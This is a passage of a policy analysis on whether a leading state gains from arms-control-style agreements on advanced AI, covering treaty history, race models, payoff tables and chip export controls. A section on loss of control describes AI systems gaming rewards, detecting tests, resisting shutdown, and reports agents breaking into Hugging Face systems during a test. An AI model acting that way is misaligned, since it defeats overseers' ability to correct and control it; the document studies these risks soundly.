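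Nuclear inspection has a better record. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors had significant ones. Some failures may remain undiscovered, as most of the Soviet biological weapons programme did until a defector revealed it. The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against verification being a necessary condition. Decades of negotiation have not produced a formal verification system for it (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026), yet the United States probably still gained a little. It could tolerate undetected cheating because it had nuclear weapons and no longer wanted biological ones.

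START I is the best example of a treaty that left the leader's strengths free. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was also selective. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that it covered only two countries and only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Washington Naval Treaty did the opposite, since it stopped the battleships that the United States was building faster than anyone else. The United States may still have come out ahead, because a lead in shipbuilding was worth little if Congress would not fund it. Leaving the leader's strengths free also explains less than the other conditions do. A treaty that restricts only the rival's strengths favours the leader almost by definition, but that does not explain why the rival signed it.

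The high cost of entry helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because few countries could build the necessary plants quickly or in secret. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* adds that agreements are harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology and one defection gives others a reason to follow. In 1996 Downs and colleagues already saw signs that the non-proliferation regime was weakening as nuclear weapons became relatively cheaper. Germ weapons are a counterexample, because they were cheap, yet only about a dozen countries were suspected of making them. However, armies also found them unreliable. None of the cases in the table involves a weapon that was both cheap and clearly useful, so they offer little guidance on whether a leading state could gain by restricting one.

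The right to leave made the ABM Treaty acceptable to American officials who hoped to build more interceptors later. But rivals and newcomers have the same right, and Japan and North Korea both used it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main counterexample to this condition, because the United States gained from it partly by making it permanent in 1995.

The length of notice also affects who benefits from an exit. The naval treaty required two years' notice, the ABM Treaty six months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention three months each. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that four months' notice would fall at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so three months is short. Short notice favours whichever state can build faster after leaving. That is often the leader, but in 1937 Japan was better prepared to build than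 the United States.

None of the five conditions is strictly necessary. The table also has too few cases to determine which condition matters most, especially since Washington and Moscow negotiated nearly every agreement after 1945 and signed two of them on the same day. The cases are a weak test of the conditions anyway, because the conditions were drawn from them. Another common feature is that, in most of the agreements that took effect, the leader gave up little that it would otherwise have built. This meant the leader's sacrifice was small, but it is also what one would expect if treaties seldom change much.

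### Why the record may flatter treaties

Downs and colleagues replied to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties, even without much threat of punishment. They compared relying on this finding to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

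"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, each side must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods to enforce a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. Deeper treaties need stronger punishment, so a high rate of compliance may only show that states avoided deep treaties.

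They compared American arms control agreements since 1945 with the forces that existed at signing and the way those forces were already changing. They judged each treaty without a statistical test. They considered both the Interim Agreement and SALT II shallow, and SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START I cut warheads by about 40 per cent and looked much deeper, but they doubted the comparison because the Soviet state that had built the weapons no longer existed.

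A leading state needs to know how deep a treaty is for each side. The Interim Agreement required almost nothing of the United States but may have required a great deal of the Soviet Union. A leader benefits most from an agreement that is shallow for itself and deep for its rival, but such agreements are likely to be rare because the rival also chooses what to sign.

Treaties that victors impose differ because the loser has little choice. *The Purposes of Arms Control* places the limits on Germany after the First World War in the same tradition as Rome's disarmament of Carthage. Germany cheated on its limits, as one would expect of a state bound by a deep treaty it had not wanted.

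Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure selection statistically, but she studied monetary rules. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can sign a commitment, known as Article VIII, not to restrict ordinary payments to foreigners. Her data recorded whether each of up to 133 countries had such restrictions in a given year from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing, so much of the change in behaviour came before the legal commitment.

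Some causes of signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any data. Von Stein estimated their influence indirectly by modelling the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that a standard method attributed to the treaty. After her correction, signing made a country 13 per cent less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that.

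Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed the size of her correction. When they removed only her model's correction for selection, the estimated first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. By that test, selection explained a little over a quarter of the effect, and her other modelling choices explained much of the remaining difference from earlier results. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to the original estimate. They also argued that a treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and still hold them to their promise when circumstances change.

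These percentages can't be applied to weapons, because a country that secretly arms may defeat its neighbour, while one that restricts payments mainly disappoints investors and the IMF. The method also works only when many countries face the same choice, and the missile treaties had only two parties. The closest equivalent for weapons is the research on non-proliferation, which found that treaty members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons even after correcting for their willingness to join.

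A wider review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), combined 224 studies, with a statistical analysis of the better 82. The only exceptions it found were treaties on trade and finance. But the review measured whether treaties achieved their stated aims, not whether the leading state gained. The Biological Weapons Convention did badly at achieving its aims, but the leading state probably did not do badly out of it.

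Failed negotiations are another source of bias because talks that collapse early may leave only a few memoranda in an archive, while a treaty leaves a text, a ratification debate and years of argument about compliance. The table includes one failure, the Baruch Plan, but not Britain's two attempts at a naval agreement in 1919, the Geneva conference of 1927 or the proposals to ban multiple warheads in 1970.

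Suppose a leading state tries to negotiate ten agreements. Three succeed, each with a benefit of 10, and seven fail, each with a loss of 2 from wasted time and revealed plans. Someone who studies only the successful agreements will put the average value at 10, but the average across all ten attempts is 1.6. A leading state deciding whether to open negotiations should use the lower figure.

Other errors could make some treaties look weaker than they were. A treaty can change behaviour before anyone signs it, and Simmons and Hopkins argue that these early changes may be part of its effect. Nixon's advisers thought that keeping lethal germs would limit American flexibility in arms control, and Britain had already proposed a ban. The prospect of a treaty may therefore have contributed a little to his decision to give them up. Weapons programmes that a treaty kept governments from starting are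 also hard to find in the archives. Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the missing failures.

### Limits on near-equals and rules for newcomers

The evidence that the leading state gained relative to its rivals is weakest for limits between near-equals, such as the naval and missile treaties. Each estimate of the gain depends on what one or two rivals would have built without the treaty. The treaties that rivals agree to sign should also bring the leader only small gains, since a rival that can easily refuse will usually demand something of equal value. START I is the strongest exception, but even there Soviet decline makes it hard to isolate the treaty's effect. The leader's gains from these treaties were also often temporary, because the limits lapsed.

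The case that the leading state gains relative to others is stronger where the rules keep newcomers out, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers can compare many countries over several decades, and the difference between a state with no nuclear weapons and one with thousands is enormous. The leader also keeps its own weapons, so its gain does not depend on how many more it would otherwise have built. But Downs and colleagues suspected that regimes with many members tend to require little of each, and the treaty's value to the United States depends mostly on a few members, such as South Korea, that might otherwise have built nuclear weapons.

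Selection also works differently for these few states because the United States threatened some of them and paid others, so their signatures do not show that they would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. The pressure probably made the regime deeper for them than for the average member. But the United States could have applied some of that pressure without a treaty, though with more difficulty, so the treaty accounts for only part of the relative gain.

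## How the danger of advanced AI changes the leader's calculation

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race for advanced AI. The United States might lose, or the race might start a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The new danger is that the winner might lose control of the AI it has built and could lose everything as a result. Earlier weapons could cause disasters that nobody intended, as when anthrax escaped from the laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but they could not act on their own or resist their owners.

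The danger of advanced AI changes what a leading state can expect without an agreement. In the earlier cases, both sides would usually have ended up with larger arsenals. With advanced AI, there may be a real chance that neither side ends up with anything of value. An agreement that reduces that chance benefits the leader even if the leader gives up part of its lead.

### How a state could lose control

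Loss of control means people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. Developers train many systems by rewarding good results, but the reward only approximates what they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to earn it. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may behave differently once people start using it. Testing does not fully solve this, because the most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them.

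The danger grows with a system's abilities. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a system might resist being switched off even if it were not hostile to people. Humans might be unable to correct artificial superintelligence (ASI) once it existed, since it would be far better than them at planning and persuasion.

Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking need not end in catastrophe, so the figure does not measure the chance of one. They also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

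In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident, including one by OpenAI, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. But the incident is weak evidence about superintelligence, since a system that breaks rules during a test may still be far from able to stop people from switching it off. It also does not show that rivalry with China made OpenAI careless.

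### Three models of a race

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for accepting a shared danger under the pressure of a race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some physicists still worried about it when they tested the first bomb in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, although Germany had surrendered by then.

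Researchers have since built mathematical models of such races. The three below do not include a treaty, so they are useful mainly for estimating the baseline.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

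Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e

If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A smaller lead makes this race more dangerous because it limits the leader to a lower safety level.

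More information can also increase the danger. The table shows what the model's formulas give for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

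A team that knows nothing about its chances gains too little from cutting safety to justify the danger. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close, has more reason to cut safety. These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed that assumption. In their model, two states again choose how much safety to give up for performance, but the state with the better performance only has a better chance of winning:

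chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference in performance, and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

When capabilities are public in this model, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. When the race is very decisive, the second effect is stronger, so states are safer if each knows only its own capability. Otherwise, they are safer if both capabilities are public. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes when m is 6.

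They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a government that wrongly believes it is behind may rush, but it concerns the number of missiles more than their safety.

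Both models leave out time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology as they race. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival a chance to win.

The effect of a gap depends on the rival in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The paper concludes that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A bitter enemy with a cruder version that might still work is more dangerous, because it expects to lose if it waits and so deploys early. The leader may then hurry to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so a smaller gap can reduce the danger. Armstrong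 and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ because a state can win from behind in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links recklessness to being behind, though an idealised race is only loosely comparable to one between governments.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle on more cautious behaviour. Research that lowered the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would take a risk they had avoided. Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals, who may be willing to deploy their most powerful version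 even at the higher risk.

A leading state would need to know whether its rival could still win from behind before concluding from these models that a large lead makes it safer, or that a treaty which narrows the lead adds to the danger. The models' results are more consistent on enmity, which never reduces the danger and often increases it. All the models also assume that a disaster is at least as bad as losing to the rival, which some supporters of racing would dispute.

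### What the leader gains from a lower risk

Suppose that a race between two states carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that otherwise the leader gets 70 units of benefit and the rival 30. The leader's expected benefit is then 56 units and the rival's is 24, a gap of 32. Suppose also that a treaty would cut the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, but might divide the 100 units differently.

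| Situation | Leader's expected benefit | Rival's expected benefit | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 56 | 24 | 32 | 2.33 |
| Agreement, leader's share 70 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 38 | 2.33 |
| Agreement, leader's share 65 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 28.5 | 1.86 |
| Agreement, leader's share 60 | 57 | 38 | 19 | 1.50 |
| Agreement, leader's share 55 | 52.3 | 42.8 | 9.5 | 1.22 |

The leader gains in absolute terms if its share stays above about 59. It needs about 67 to keep its expected gap over the other state, and the full 70 to keep the ratio between their benefits, because a lower chance of disaster raises both states' expected benefits in the same proportion. A government that cares only about the ratio would not give up any of its share to avoid a disaster, however likely.

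The rival gains as long as the leader's share is below about 75. Any share between 59 and 75 is therefore better for both states than racing, and between 70 and 75 the leader does not lose on any measure. But the states would still have to agree on a share, and Fearon thought disputes of this kind could delay a deal for years.

In Grieco's formula, k measures the leader's concern about the rival gaining more than it does. With a share of 65, the leader gains 5.75 and the rival gains 9.25, so the leader signs if k is below about 1.6. With a share of 60, the leader gains only 1 and the rival gains 14, so the leader signs only if k is below about 0.08.

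The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. The next table assumes that an agreement always removes three-quarters of the danger.

| Chance of disaster in a race | Chance under an agreement | Share the leader needs for an absolute gain | Share it needs to keep its gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 68 | 69 |
| 12% | 3% | 64 | 68 |
| 20% | 5% | 59 | 67 |
| 40% | 10% | 47 | 63 |

Suppose the best available deal gives the leader a share of 65. If the leader wants the largest benefit for itself, racing is better when the chance of disaster is below about 9 per cent, but if it wants the largest gap over its rival, that threshold rises to about 31 per cent. Two officials who agree that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about which goal to pursue.

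An agreement that works badly is worth much less. If secret projects or other countries kept the chance of disaster at 15 per cent instead of 5, the leader would need a share of about 66 for an absolute gain and 69 to keep its gap. But the example may understate the harm of a disaster by counting it as zero. If each state would instead lose 100 units in a disaster, an agreement that cuts the danger from 20 to 5 per cent gives the leader an absolute gain at any share above about 43.

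The danger does not by itself give the leader a reason to stop alone. If it stood aside and its rival took the 70 units with the same 20 per cent chance of disaster, the leader would expect 24 units instead of 56. It would do better by racing at any level of danger short of certain disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point with a model in which the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each state's decision. The winner in that model takes everything, so a state has even more to lose by stepping aside.

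The danger has more influence in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while the level they can safely reach rises. The firms can race forever only if the risk of disaster is low. Unlike the leader in the previous paragraph, each firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

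### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing to ASI are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and follow out its consequences:

- A rival that expected such an advantage would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and leave little time for safety.
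- The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Quick improvement would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control it.
- Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could then end American democracy.

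Some authors conclude that the leading state and its rival face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

The difference affects how well an agreement must work. Suppose that each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that the other will do the same. If racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be at least 50 per cent. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. Katzke and Futerman's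 optimism about imperfect verification therefore depends on their claim that winning alone would be nearly as bad as losing.

Their own example shows how a government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building ASI if the United States holds back. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it will build. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building ASI below 10 per cent to change its mind.

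The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a lead and then "cash in" part of it for extra work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, which partly supports his plan. But the leader must also be willing to give up part of its lead, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be. They also doubt that China would wait peacefully while the United States pulled ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

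Other critics doubt the danger itself. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from ASI. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. If Fearon is right about nuclear forces, the case for an agreement is weaker, but so is the case for racing, since the winner could not disarm its rival. The leader would then be competing for a more ordinary economic and military advantage, and Katzke and Futerman's argument has much less force there because it is about a race for decisive superiority.

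All these calculations also depend on what China would do without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is racing to superintelligence, and they think American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, the United States gives up less by holding back than supporters of racing believe, and racing makes a Chinese project more likely. However, public behaviour is poor evidence about a secret project. Better intelligence would help Washington judge the risk, but based on Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it could also make a decisive race more dangerous if it revealed that China was close behind.

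## Keeping advanced AI from other states

A leading state could also use rules on AI to keep the most dangerous systems in the hands of a few states, as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States has an unusual means of enforcing such rules, because developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and American and allied companies control most of the supply.

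### Two proposals for controlling chips

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, testing models for dangerous capabilities and restricting those that could cause a catastrophe.
- The states that profit most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
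- They would keep non-members from building or obtaining high-risk systems, using export controls on chips, limits on cloud computing and better security against theft.

The shared benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and export controls would stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring those rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. The threat is serious because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

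The coalition would have to offer benefits that are valuable but hard for a government to keep if it leaves. A government that received chips could leave and keep them. It could also keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw, but a government that fears losing that access will value it less.

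O'Keefe conceded that the coalition would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. Verdier's condition for joining the nuclear treaty shows why. Suppose a state would gain 8 by building dangerous AI, the coalition offers it benefits worth 3, and it would lose 6 if cut off from chips. It joins, because 3 plus 6 is more than 8. If Chinese chips made up for two-thirds of the loss, the state would lose only 2 by being excluded, and the coalition would have to raise its benefits from 3 to more than 6 to keep it in.

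Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain major rivals. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong place could switch itself off.

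The narrower aim has a better historical precedent, since the Soviet Union, like the United States, wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. China also has reasons to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. But American chip controls mostly target China, which makes China harder to enlist as a partner. A coalition of allies can do without China only as long as China cannot supply the states the coalition excludes.

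The United States can attract members to a coalition on AI. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Their decisions are weak evidence that governments would accept O'Keefe's safety rules, because those rules would require them to restrict their own companies.

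### How far AI resembles uranium

The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for the models that developers train on them.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Takes a large plant | Takes one of the world's most advanced factories | Takes seconds, by copying a file |
| Tracking | Inspectors can measure it | Sellers can record each chip, and officials can look for it | A stolen copy may leave little trace |
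| Peaceful uses | Mainly energy, medicine and research | Very wide | Very wide |
| Recall | Possible if inspectors find it | Possible if inspectors find them | Nearly impossible after publication |

Controls on AI are more economically costly than nuclear controls because AI has a wider range of peaceful uses. A country can manage without enriching uranium if others sell it reactor fuel, but a country without AI chips may fall behind in many industries at once.

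*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison note that private companies do much of the AI research and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. She also reports the objection that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between its members and everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, link the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, as Nuti does. They think the United States and China would need a shared idea of what makes AI stable or dangerous before agreeing on similar rules.

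### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

A leader can also offer a follower something for staying out of a race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the follower stops doing research. Two states are working towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the competition between them for good. Each round of the model has four steps:

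1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. The states learn whether a discovery has produced the breakthrough. If so, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later round.
4. If not, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, they go back to racing and never renew the deal.

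Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and the two states split that value equally if both have the discovery. The leader starts with five discoveries and the follower with three. The leader then makes a sixth.

| Discoveries held | Leader's benefit per round | Follower's benefit per round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 5 and 3 | 3.15 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| Leader shares: 6 and 4 | 3.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
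| Leader does not share, follower finds nothing: 6 and 3 | 4.05 | 1.35 | 2.70 |

If the follower would do its own research without a deal, sharing doesn't change the expected gap between the two states. Sharing narrows the gap by 0.45 a round compared with a follower that does no research and receives nothing. But in the model, a follower doing research makes discoveries as often as the leader, which narrows the expected gap by the same amount. Compared with a race, the deal also makes the leader certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the leader suffers fewer accidents. The follower gives up its chance of winning, but it saves the cost of research and still receives new knowledge.

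Whether both states accept depends on the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager plot a case in which winning is worth 1 a round and losing costs 4:

- If the follower is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning.
- If it is two behind, both states prefer the deal.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway.

If losing lowered a state's payoff by only 1, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because the leader would have less to fear from a race.

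A deal does not always require a moderate gap. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a follower that is far behind may accept a deal or give up. A leader with a large lead may also share if accidents are harmful enough, to stop the follower's experiments. When ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap makes a deal work, because both states gain more by breaking it. A leader that wants a deal therefore cannot assume that a larger lead will help. Export controls that widen the gap might persuade a close follower to settle, but they might also make the leader too confident to offer anything.

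The deal can sometimes work without verification. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use the results, and an accident would expose the research. It may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or costly. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to share one at fixed intervals. This can work if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and each is unlikely to be the breakthrough. But a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell this from cheating.

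Each version prevents only one state from checking on the other. Both also work best when the breakthrough is distant, so they are less reassuring if governments think it is close.

If the leader pays the follower with money, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself and moves further ahead. The follower's threat to race then weakens, and the leader has less reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the money and race at once. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take it and then race. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough for its threat to remain credible, but Stafford and Trager found some cases in which only payments work.

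A real rival would probably find the end of the deal hardest to accept, because the follower has to let the leader reach transformative AI and then live with the result. A small state might agree to this, much as many accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though historians dispute how much the promise of civilian technology influenced them. China would be giving up far more than a small state. The model leaves out war and sabotage, either of which a government might prefer to permanent inferiority. It also doesn't specify how to measure a unit of knowledge, though Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it discovered before a certain date.

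### American chip export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of keeping AI from a rival. They depend on allied countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, though they are not a treaty and China never agreed to them.

The United States began restricting sales of its most powerful AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded by selling modified versions of its A100 and H100. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, reported that the Biden administration banned the modified chips too in October 2023. From that November, companies based in China also needed licences for chips they wanted to use in other countries.

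In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule covered advanced chips and the weights of advanced models, and sorted every country into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close American allies. This came close to a worldwide non-proliferation system, except that the United States wrote the rules alone. In May, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration was planning to replace it with something simpler.

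Policy towards China then changed several times. The administration stopped Nvidia's sales in April 2025 and let it resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to the Associated Press's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). In December, Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip.

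The rules for the H200 followed in January 2026. Newsday reported that an outside reviewer must examine the chips before export, that China may not use them for military purposes, and that it may import at most half as many as American customers buy. The import limit is a ratio, like the limits in the naval treaty of 1922.

A ratio for new purchases does not preserve an existing ratio, though. If the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one, the ratio is ten to one and the gap is nine. If the United States then adds two units and China adds one, the ratio falls to six to one while the gap rises to ten. American companies also buy better chips than the H200, so the real ratio might not fall this far. But officials who care about the ratio have more reason to oppose the sales than those who care about the gap.

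The permission had little immediate effect. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). He also promised to do more against smuggling. At the end of May, the department reminded exporters that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Quartz (2026), the reminder followed questions about whether Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

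Beijing has its own restrictions. The Decoder reported that it had told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia hardware to strengthen the domestic chip industry. Chinese officials thought local chips could replace Nvidia's for running finished models, which requires less powerful chips than training new ones.

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe what AI China would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. They have probably contributed to a large American advantage in computing power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. The controls do not explain the whole advantage, since American companies also invested far more. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

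The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which critics often cite as evidence that the controls failed, is better evidence that the first rules were too loose than that the later ones cannot work. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of $6 million, though the full cost of developing it was probably much higher. The company used H800 chips, one of the modified versions that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rules.

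Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had harmed innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This supports the fear that controls encourage competitors to improve. But the study did not measure how many more AI systems Chinese laboratories could have trained with more chips.

The controls may help the United States for some years and harm it later. They limit China's computing power now, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Beijing probably wanted to be self-sufficient anyway, so the controls would cause only part of the later harm. They also cost American firms sales immediately. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of sales in one quarter of 2025 because of new restrictions.

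### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best models of any kind by about four months. The second figure matters more for non-proliferation, because if any developer publishes a comparable model four months later, keeping the original secret delays other states by only that long.

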